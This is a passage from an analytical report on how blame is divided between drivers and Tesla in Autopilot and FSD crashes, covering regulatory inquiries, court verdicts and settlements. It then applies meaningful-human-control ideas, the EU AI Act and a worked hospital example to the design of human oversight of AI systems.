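NHTSA's later inquiries mainly concern FSD. The most advanced, EA26-002, covers 3.2 million cars and examines whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view, and whether it warns the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, FSD either failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

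NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. If so, even an attentive driver might have lacked information she needed to supervise FSD, since she can see fog but not how well the cameras are working in it.

| Inquiry | Subject | Progress |
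|---|---|---|
| Recall query | Whether the Autopilot recall worked | Opened April 2024 |
| Audit query | Late reporting of crashes by Tesla | Opened August 2025 |
| Preliminary evaluation | Red lights, wrong-way driving and other traffic violations under FSD; 2.9 million cars | Opened October 2025; Tesla received more time to answer in January 2026 |
| Engineering analysis | FSD in poor visibility; 3.2 million cars | Upgraded March 2026; further questions to Tesla in July |
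| Special crash investigation | A fatal crash in Katy, Texas | Opened June 2026 |
| Petition | Speeding by Robotaxis in school zones; about 1,000 cars | Under review in October 2026 |

An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, while a petition only asks NHTSA to investigate. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes the petition, which concerns Tesla's taxi service. In the traffic-violation case, NHTSA knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports by the time it sent Tesla detailed questions, according to Stocktwits' *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens*. NHTSA recorded that Tesla asked for more time because it had 8,313 records left to check by hand.

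Other cases have ended without a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed an inquiry into Tesla's remote-driving feature in April 2026 because the crashes were rare and minor and Tesla had updated the software. NHTSA also closed another into unexpected braking, but said that the closure did not rule out a defect.

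### The accelerator in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 ran into a house in Katy at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. NTSB's preliminary report from July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), identifies the system as FSD (Supervised) and states that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Tesla's head of artificial intelligence had said the same on social media three weeks before the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

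This is strong evidence against the idea that FSD initiated the acceleration. It doesn't yet establish whether the driver is to blame, because the pedal data show that he pressed the accelerator but not why. If he was unconscious, he physically influenced the car but had no control in the 2012 group's sense, and blame would depend on whether he had reason to expect that he might pass out. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause and could still examine why the car allowed full acceleration on a residential street with a 30 mph limit.

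### California's case against the names

In July 2022, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading buyers. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to marketing that suggested the car could make whole trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla replied that it had always told drivers to supervise the car, that the DMV had known about the names for years, and that the constitution protected its right to use them.

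After a hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the DMV and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding that December. It dropped the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before the sales suspension would take effect. Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2024. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so sales could continue.

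Tesla objected that no customer had complained about the name. The DMV did not need a complaint, because the case was about whether the advertising was misleading. For the same reason, the ruling is not evidence that the name caused any particular crash.

Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, wrote after the Williston crash that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on, but that the public might conclude from the name "Autopilot" that they don't need to pay attention. NHTSA made a similar point in 2024 and noted that other carmakers prefer words such as "assist" and "team".

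### Conduct, design and false impressions

The authorities agree on the driver's duty and authority but differ on what went wrong with her ability. One explanation is that she gave it up, for instance by playing a game. Another is that Tesla designed a car in which her ability would predictably decline while her duty stayed the same. A third is that she overestimated the car's ability and so did not realize how much it depended on hers.

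The NTSB's probable causes include both the driver's conduct and the car's design. NHTSA's defect finding is mainly about design, since the agency called the drivers' misuse "foreseeable" and the crashes avoidable. NHTSA also described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and California's case was entirely about that false impression.

The three fatal crashes fit these explanations to different degrees. Williston fits the criticism of the design well, because the car let the driver go for almost six minutes without touching the wheel. In Delray Beach, Autopilot had been on for ten seconds, which is too short to wear down anyone's vigilance. The driver may have trusted Autopilot to see the truck, or he may already have been distracted. A false impression of Autopilot explains less in Mountain View, because the driver knew the car made mistakes at that spot.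 He could have put down his phone, so he bears some blame on almost any view. But Tesla's monitoring let him keep using it, and his mistake does not excuse the steering error that started the crash.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Renaming Autopilot would have done little to help the Mountain View driver, and a driver in fog would still not know what FSD can see if the car had a better camera. Limiting Autosteer to suitable roads would probably have prevented the crashes in Williston and Delray Beach, whatever the drivers believed, because neither road was a limited-access highway.

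### Tesla's replies and its safety statistics

Tesla has usually blamed the driver. After the Mountain View crash, it said that the car's logs showed the driver had been warned to put his hands on the wheel, as Claims Journal (2019) reports. The NTSB found that those warnings came more than 15 minutes before the crash. After jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 death in Key Largo, Florida, the company told a federal court that the driver alone was to blame, according to Stempel in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

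Tesla's broader defence is that Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, and an average of about one per 702,000 miles for all US cars.

These figures are hard to interpret, partly because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose a car crashes once per 4 million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere, whether Autopilot or a person is driving. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles are on highways, Autopilot would average one crash per 3.1 million miles and manual driving one per 1.3 million. Autopilot would look more than twice as safe, but only because more of its miles are on highways.

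Tesla also receives no data on some crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. A damaged antenna or poor mobile reception can prevent Tesla from receiving data on even a severe crash. Comparing airbag crashes in Teslas with all police-reported crashes in other cars would make Teslas look five or six times safer even if they were equally safe.

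When NHTSA closed its Williston case in 2017, it reported that the rate of Tesla crashes with airbag deployments had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. Quality Control Systems, a small research company, sued to obtain the data and found in 2019 that the mileage before installation was missing for many of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. Those cars may not represent the whole fleet, so the result doesn't show that Autosteer was dangerous, but it removes the support for the 40% figure.

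A fair comparison would need a complete count of crashes and the miles driven in each mode on each kind of road. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report such crashes and mileage. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving.

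## How courts have divided blame between Tesla and its drivers

The NTSB and NHTSA look for causes and defects, while courts decide who owes money to the people hurt in a crash. Courts sometimes assign each party a percentage of the fault. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* became the first federal jury to do so for a fatal Autopilot crash.

### How a jury can blame both

Under strict product liability, a victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Florida, where the *Benavides* crash happened, has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could foresee. Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced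 the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate, but a manufacturer need not warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about.

A driver's misuse does not automatically clear the manufacturer, because misuse is often foreseeable. The manufacturer can be liable even if a defect was not the main cause of the injury. If the jury finds several causes, it divides the fault into percentages, which lawyers call comparative fault. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own percentage.

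### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo from his office, about 100 miles away. He was on the phone with an airline to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

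The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) states that Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 mph on a road like this one. McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster, which overrode the cruise control's speed but left Autosteer on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed him a message that the cruise control would not brake.

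The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert. No reason for the shutoff was recorded.

The two sides disagreed about what else pressing the accelerator had switched off, including whether it had disabled automatic emergency braking. They agreed that Autopilot stayed partly on, because McGee never pressed the pedal far enough to disengage it completely. So in the last seconds, McGee was controlling the speed without watching the road, while the car was steering.

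McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. A car at 62 mph takes 11 seconds to cover that distance, which is plenty of time for an attentive driver to stop.

### What each side argued

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that spotting stop signs was his job. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed to avoid it than Tesla. They also accepted that people run that stop sign without Autopilot, and that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car.

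The plaintiffs, Benavides's family and Angulo, argued that McGee's lapse was a predictable result of Tesla's design. They criticized three features:

- Drivers could use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for. General Motors was already blocking its Super Cruise system on unsuitable roads.
- The car did too little to keep drivers attentive.
- The car detected the obstacles but neither warned McGee nor braked.

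McGee's own record was the strongest evidence on the second point. In the three months he owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattention. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final trip, he had been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought that suspending Autopilot for a week after three lockouts would have prevented the crash.

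The evidence about Tesla's marketing was weaker. McGee said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. But nothing showed that he had heard Elon Musk's claims about Autopilot, and the plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, had no data showing that the name confused drivers.

Tesla replied that its braking system was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Tesla's expert ran night tests with a similar Tahoe, but switched off the test cars' driver assistance. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury see those tests because they would be a fair comparison if McGee had overridden the system. She excluded daytime tests at 25 mph.

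### The ruling before trial

Tesla asked Bloom for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. At that stage a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs. In June 2025 she dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, Fortune (2025) reports. She let the jury hear the claims about design and warnings, and the request for punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025).

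Bloom accepted that McGee was responsible for driving safely and had failed to do so, but this did not make him solely responsible for the collision. She compared him to a captain who knows he is responsible for the voyage but believes that his copilot can step in. A driver can likewise understand his duty and still overestimate how much help he will get.

This also answered Tesla's argument that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and a reasonable person might not find that danger obvious, even though everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road.

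### The verdict in numbers

The trial began in July, and the jury found against Tesla on 1 August 2025 after deliberating for about seven hours, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's own losses at $70 million.

| | Total loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
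|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Both | $129 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to $242.57 million. McGee did not have to pay the $86.43 million because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

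The jury could award punitive damages only if it found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning conscious disregard for other people's lives or safety. The judge told jurors to consider what Tesla knew, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had. Tesla was worth about a trillion dollars at the time, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The punitive award was 0.02% of that, although the firm's article gives a figure a hundred times smaller.

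### The appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It again argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and objected that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Musk's statements, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the car's data. It also called the compensation excessive, because the jury had awarded Angulo $70 million, although his lawyers had asked for $54 million.

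Bloom refused in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). The appeal was still pending in early December 2026.

Business groups and three states have filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that the car met 2019 industry standards and that ordinary buyers did not expect the features the plaintiffs say it lacked. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, addresses only the punitive damages, arguing that a company should not be punished if it followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk and was less at fault than someone else.

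Both rely on *Tesla v. Banner*, which arose from the fatal crash in Delray Beach. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let the driver's family seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing Autopilot. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it had not reached trial. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that the family made its request only after both sides had finished gathering evidence.

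The plaintiffs argue that Autopilot was defective, that it encouraged the inattention Tesla blames on McGee, and that Tesla released it before it was safe. Bloom's rulings support them on the main point, that a jury could reasonably find both McGee and Tesla at fault.

Even if Tesla remains liable, the size of the punitive award depends partly on whether courts calculate Florida's cap from the total compensatory damages or only Tesla's share. The state generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The plaintiffs apply the cap to the whole $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters apply it to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would allow up to $127.71 million. They cite a 2023 tobacco case in which Florida's Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the company's half of the compensation. They also argue that the US Constitution allows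 no more than a one-to-one ratio here.

| If the appeals court ... | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds the judgment | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| applies the cap to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| allows only a one-to-one ratio | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| rejects punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
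| finds that Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The court could also order a new trial. The supporters have a good argument about the cap, because tripling the full $129 million would make Tesla's punishment depend partly on McGee's fault. The Chamber gives the extreme example of a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss. It would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

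The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict or apply the lower cap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems stalled in committee in March 2026.

### Two earlier verdicts for Tesla

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California state courts in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a kerb on a city street in 2019 and the airbag broke her jaw. The second concerned a crash that killed Micah Lee when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 mph and hit a tree. The crash also badly injured his two passengers, Lindsey Molander and her eight-year-old son.

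| | *Hsu*, April 2023 | *Molander*, October 2023 | *Benavides*, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was hurt | The driver | The driver and two passengers | Two bystanders |
| Was Autopilot on? | Yes | Disputed | Yes, at least partly |
| Main complaint | Autopilot and the airbag failed | A malfunction steered the car off the road | The design and warnings let drivers become inattentive |
| Evidence against the driver | Used Autopilot on a city street despite the manual | Had drunk alcohol | Reached for his phone while speeding |
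| Result | Tesla not liable | No manufacturing defect, by 9 votes to 3 | Tesla 33% at fault |

The juries in the three cases had to decide different questions. The *Molander* jury had to decide whether that particular car had a manufacturing defect, and so could find for Tesla without approving of how Autopilot monitored drivers. The *Benavides* jury had to judge the design of every car like McGee's. It also had records showing that Tesla's system had detected McGee's inattention 23 times and let him continue.

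In *Hsu*, the injured person had herself ignored the manual, and jurors said afterwards that Tesla had warned her clearly. The *Benavides* victims had not agreed to any warnings and had no influence over the car. Jurors may well have found it harder to deny them damages, although the passengers in *Molander* were also blameless and lost their case.

The timing also differed, since both California trials ended before Tesla's December 2023 recall and NHTSA's findings about Autopilot. Three verdicts are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

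### A driver prosecuted alone

Criminal courts do not divide fault into percentages. In December 2019, a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla.

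A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the wheel. The car's data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

Aziz Riad's conviction does not show that Tesla was blameless. The prosecutor only had to prove that Riad was grossly negligent and that his negligence caused the deaths. A one-third share of fault for Tesla's design, like the share the jury later assigned to Tesla in *Benavides*, would not have given him a defence. Because he did not contest the charges, no criminal jury considered how much Autopilot contributed to his inattention.

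### The settlements

Most cases never reach a jury. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, the driver killed in Mountain View. In September 2025, a few weeks after the *Benavides* verdict, it settled a case over the death of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old boy killed when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his father's pickup truck.

By July 2026 Tesla had also settled a lawsuit over the death of Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman in Arizona. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that she got out of her car in 2023 to direct traffic around a crash that sun glare had caused. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit her at high speed. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Glare is one of the conditions in NHTSA's investigation of FSD. A trial might have shown how much the driver could have known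 about what the cameras were missing.

In September 2026, Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, less than two months before trial. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reports that his Model S hit a fire truck that was blocking a California motorway with its lights flashing. The crash killed him and seriously injured his brother, who was in the passenger seat. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes, and Mendoza Martinez had kept a hand on the wheel for most of that time.

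In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria had rejected Tesla's request to dismiss the family's misrepresentation claims, calling the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". A judge ruling on such a request assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the family would still have had to prove at trial that the name had misled Mendoza.

These settlements reveal little about fault, because the terms are secret and companies often settle cases they expect to win. Suppose Tesla thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, but would owe $100 million if it lost and $3 million in legal costs either way. Going to trial would cost it $23 million on average, so settling for $15 million would be cheaper. A company may also pay to keep its internal documents out of court, and a family may accept less than it could win because it needs the money or wants the case to end.

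Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the *Benavides* trial. Leaving out legal costs, and assuming Tesla would either win completely or face the larger verdict it received, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla put its chance of losing below about 25%. Tesla may have settled later cases because it now thinks juries are less predictable, rather than because it changed its view of who was at fault.

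### Whether the verdicts follow the rule

McGee's 67% share of the blame fits the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, ability and control. He was free to brake and would have had about 11 seconds to do it. He was unable to stop at the end, but that was his own doing, because he had chosen the speed and could have left the phone on the floor.

Tesla could do almost nothing in the last five seconds, but it had made the important decisions much earlier. It chose where drivers could use Autosteer and how easily they could get around a lockout, and it recorded McGee's behavior. So it had both the authority and the ability to restrict him. A rule limited to the moment of the crash would exclude all of this.

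It is harder to say whether 33% was the right share. The percentages measure fault, and the jury could not calculate them from each party's influence on the crash. If the plaintiffs were right, the crash required both McGee's lapse and Tesla's design. Another jury might have chosen 20% or 50%, and each percentage point was worth $1.29 million.

The punitive damages depend on what Tesla knew and how it acted on that knowledge, not on its share in causing the death, so a company that contributed little to a death could in principle deserve severe punishment. The rule still applies in one respect, since it would be unfair to punish Tesla for McGee's conduct, but it doesn't set how much Tesla should pay for its own conduct.

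Critics say that such verdicts reward recklessness by moving the cost from careless drivers to manufacturers. The Chamber adds that Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had sold the car without driver assistance, because nobody would then have expected the car to monitor McGee or brake for him. It calls the result an "innovation tax" and warns that juries will judge old designs by newer standards.

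The money from the verdict goes to Angulo and to Benavides's family. McGee received none of it, and Tesla did not pay his share of the damages. A driver injured in Florida today who was as much at fault as McGee could not recover even a third of his losses, because a 2023 law bars claims by people who are more than half responsible for their own injuries.

The concern about innovation is more serious, and it applies more to some of the plaintiffs' complaints than to others. Braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false braking, so a jury that demands it could make cars more dangerous. But a longer lockout for a driver who has already had several, or blocking Autosteer on a road like Card Sound Road, would not cause false braking. These measures limit how drivers can misuse the feature and leave it available to everyone else.

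The critics also say that driver assistance in general saves lives. Much of that benefit comes from features such as automatic emergency braking, which Tesla could sell without Autosteer. IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so a verdict that made carmakers more cautious about partial automation might lead to fewer deaths than the critics fear.

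## Consistency as a design rule for human-AI teams

Tesla made its most important decisions about McGee's car long before he dropped his phone. Developers of other AI systems also decide in advance what human supervisors will be able and allowed to do. Researchers have therefore extended the 2012 group's rule from cars to AI in general, mainly through the idea of meaningful human control.

### Meaningful human control

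The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The idea is that people should stay in control of such systems and so remain morally responsible for what the systems do. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. A system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who understands it both technically and morally.

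These conditions do not tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties that are more practical in *Meaningful human control*. One of their examples is a hiring program that scores video interviews by the candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark and receives a list of the candidates who passed, without an explanation of their scores.

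One property is an explicit limit on where the system *ought* to operate, as well as where it can. People can use a hammer as a weapon but ought not to. For the hiring program, designers would have to consider that the employer wants to reduce discrimination and that candidates want to decide how they present themselves.

Consistency also requires people and machines to have compatible models of the task and of each other's limits. For example, if a program measures "teamwork" by something an employer would not recognize as teamwork, the employer will misread the scores.

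The property closest to the rule is that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues took the limits from the 2012 group and, like that group, held only people responsible for what a machine does. Final authority alone is not enough to satisfy this property. A manager may have the last word on hiring, but if she merely signs off on a program's recommendations, she is badly placed to act on her responsibility.

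In a passage of practical advice, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that authority should not be smaller than ability, when they mean that it should not be greater. This slip matters with AI because the reversed limit would oblige the employer to let the program reject candidates as soon as it could do so competently, while the intended limit keeps the program from making decisions it is bad at.

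The remaining property is a link between the AI's actions and human decisions. Whoever sets the pass mark should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and a rejected candidate's lawyer should be able to find out later who set it. This requires records of both the human decisions and the program's output.

The thirteen researchers, all at Delft University of Technology, developed the properties by brainstorming and grouping their ideas. They did not test whether systems with these properties work better.

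### The organisations around the operator

The bow-tie model of Flemisch and colleagues covers more of the people behind a system. It is based on the bow-tie diagrams that safety engineers in the chemical industry use to analyse accidents, with the dangerous event in the middle, what led up to it on the left, and its consequences on the right. Flemisch and colleagues put a person working with a machine in the middle and add larger layers on both sides: connected systems, organisations, societies and the global environment.

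The model distinguishes direct control, exercised in the present, from indirect control, exercised earlier. A driver steering a car has direct control. A government that writes rules of engagement influences a battle indirectly, through the soldiers who learn the rules or the engineers who build them into weapons. Indirect control weakens with time and complexity because nobody can foresee every situation. Flemisch and colleagues expect that beyond some point most people would no longer call it control.

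Designers can also make repairs in the outer layers. In May 2010, trading programs contributed to a sudden stock market crash. The programs acted faster than any person could supervise, so better training for individual traders would not have been enough. Regulators responded with new rules for the market.

Flemisch and colleagues describe the diagram as a rough mind map. It does not divide responsibility among the layers. Almost any accident has some connection to society as a whole. They suggest that analysts stop at the scale beyond which they expect no substantial effects, but two analysts could easily disagree about which scale that is.

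### Listing the functions of autonomous weapons

In 2016, Canellas and Haga applied mismatch analysis to autonomous weapons. Governments had discussed these weapons at three annual UN meetings without agreeing on how much human control to require or who should be held responsible for deaths. Canellas and Haga thought the talks had stalled because the participants lacked a common technical language. Some proposed requirements were too vague for an engineer to know what to build. For example, the campaign group Article 36 wanted operators to have "adequate" information about the context of an attack, while the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted "full" awareness of it.

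Canellas and Haga proposed listing the functions in an attack and recording whether the operator or the weapon performs each one. They did this for both groups' definitions of meaningful human control and for three classes of weapon defined by the US Department of Defense. All three classes would be illegal under either definition. The definitions gave the human control over engaging targets, whereas the department's classes gave that control to the weapon.

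They also recommended counting mismatches between authority and responsibility, as researchers had done for cockpits, to decide which functions people should perform. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* also describes the debate as essentially about dividing roles between people and machines, but questions whether the debate needs a call for meaningful human control.

A list of functions can show exactly where two sides disagree, but not which side is right. The list also needs a column for ability. For example, one German vehicle-defense system fires at incoming missiles in less than 400 milliseconds, so a soldier who had to approve each shot would have the authority to stop it but no time to decide.

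### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has put part of the rule into law. Its AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some that select job applicants. *Article 14* sets out what the provider, usually the developer, must make possible, and *Article 26* covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

| What the overseer must have | Who must ensure it | Corresponding concept |
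|---|---|---|
| The means to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Provider | Ability |
| The means to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Provider | Ability |
| The means to disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop it safely | Provider | Authority and ability |
| Competence and training | Deployer | Ability |
| Authority | Deployer | Authority |
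| "Necessary support" | Deployer | Ability, if support includes time |

The provider's duties in the table apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before acting on a match, the deployer must have at least two competent, trained and authorized people verify it separately, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

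These requirements resemble the 2012 group's limits, but neither article mentions how much time an overseer needs. Knowing that people rely too much on machines will not necessarily stop her from doing so. In the experiments on hindsight, warnings did not remove the bias.

Neither article applied yet in early December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

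High-risk systems already in use on those dates will generally be exempt from the requirements unless their designs change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. The amendment also weakened a duty that covers nearly all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

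The articles also do not specify who is blamed for errors. They assign duties to the provider and the deployer but do not limit the overseer's responsibility. An employer could appoint an overseer without enough training, in breach of Article 26, and still discipline her for missing an error. Her lawyer could cite that breach, but Article 26 does not make it a defence.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that accountability becomes clearer if people can prove that they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. This could protect a careful overseer, but she would have to find the proof herself. Under Article 26, the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs may record that she clicked "approve" after 30 seconds without recording that 50 other cases were waiting.

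### A design procedure

A designer can combine these ideas with the 2012 group's concepts in five steps:

1. List the functions, including rare ones such as stopping the AI, and those that people perform before or after the operator's shift, such as updating it.
2. For each function, mark who is able to perform it, who is allowed to, who actually does, and who answers for the result. Judge ability by the worst realistic moment.
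3. Look for people who answer for something they are not able or allowed to do, and for people or machines that are allowed to do something they can't do properly.
4. Choose a repair for each mismatch.
5. Fill in the table again, because a repair can create new functions, and repeat this whenever the AI, the staff or the work changes.

In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) would add marks for decision points, where a person or machine has a choice of action, and for responsibility points, where they identify the consequences of their decisions. Marking both can reveal a person who makes hundreds of decisions without learning the outcome of any of them.

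### A doctor and a prescribing agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that reads patients' records overnight and proposes changes to their medication. The agent sends an order to the pharmacy only after the doctor on duty approves it. The agent makes 240 proposals per shift, and a proper check takes three minutes, so checking them all would take 12 hours. The doctor also has patients to see and can spare only two hours, which is 30 seconds per proposal.

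She may reject any proposal, but only the IT department, which is closed at night, can pause the agent. Hospital policy makes her responsible for every order she approves.

| Function | Able | Allowed | Acting | Answerable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which drugs the agent handles | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Consistent |
| Checking proposals | Doctor, for 40 of the 240 | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | She lacks the ability to check 200 of them properly |
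| Pausing the agent when it repeats an error | Doctor, if she had a button | IT department | Nobody at night | Doctor | She lacks authority |
| Updating the agent | Developer | Developer | Developer | Doctor, for the orders that result | She lacks ability and authority |

An ordinary job description would probably miss most of this. It would say that a qualified doctor approves every order, which is true.

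To compare repairs, suppose 12 of the 240 proposals contain a dangerous mistake. A proper check catches 90% of such mistakes, and a 30-second glance catches 30%. The doctor now glances at every proposal, so an average of 8.4 of the 12 mistakes (70%) reach patients each shift.

The hospital could increase the doctor's ability to check doses by displaying each proposed dose beside the relevant test results, so that a proper check takes one minute, and by freeing another two hours of her time. She could then check all 240 proposals, and only 1.2 mistakes would get through. The display has to take the results directly from the laboratory's records, because relying on the agent's summary would hide the agent's reading errors from her.

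**More authority.** The hospital could give her a button that pauses the agent. This wouldn't reduce isolated mistakes, but it could prevent repeated ones. Suppose half of the 12 mistakes have a common cause, such as a laboratory that has changed its units, and she pauses the agent when she first catches one of these six. On average, 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁶, or about 2.1, of the six would get through instead of 4.2. Together with the 4.2 isolated mistakes that still get through, about 6.3 would reach patients.

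The hospital could automate less by limiting the agent to 40 proposals per shift, which she has time to check properly. These would contain two mistakes on average, and 0.2 would get through. Staff would have to write the other 200 orders themselves, and if 2% of those contained dangerous mistakes, that would add four.

The hospital could reduce the doctor's responsibility by announcing that it, not she, answers for orders she had no time to check. If nothing else changed, 8.4 mistakes would still reach patients. But the narrower duty would also let her check only the riskiest proposals. If pharmacists picked out the 40 riskiest, which contained eight of the 12 mistakes, she would catch 7.2 mistakes and 4.8 would reach patients.

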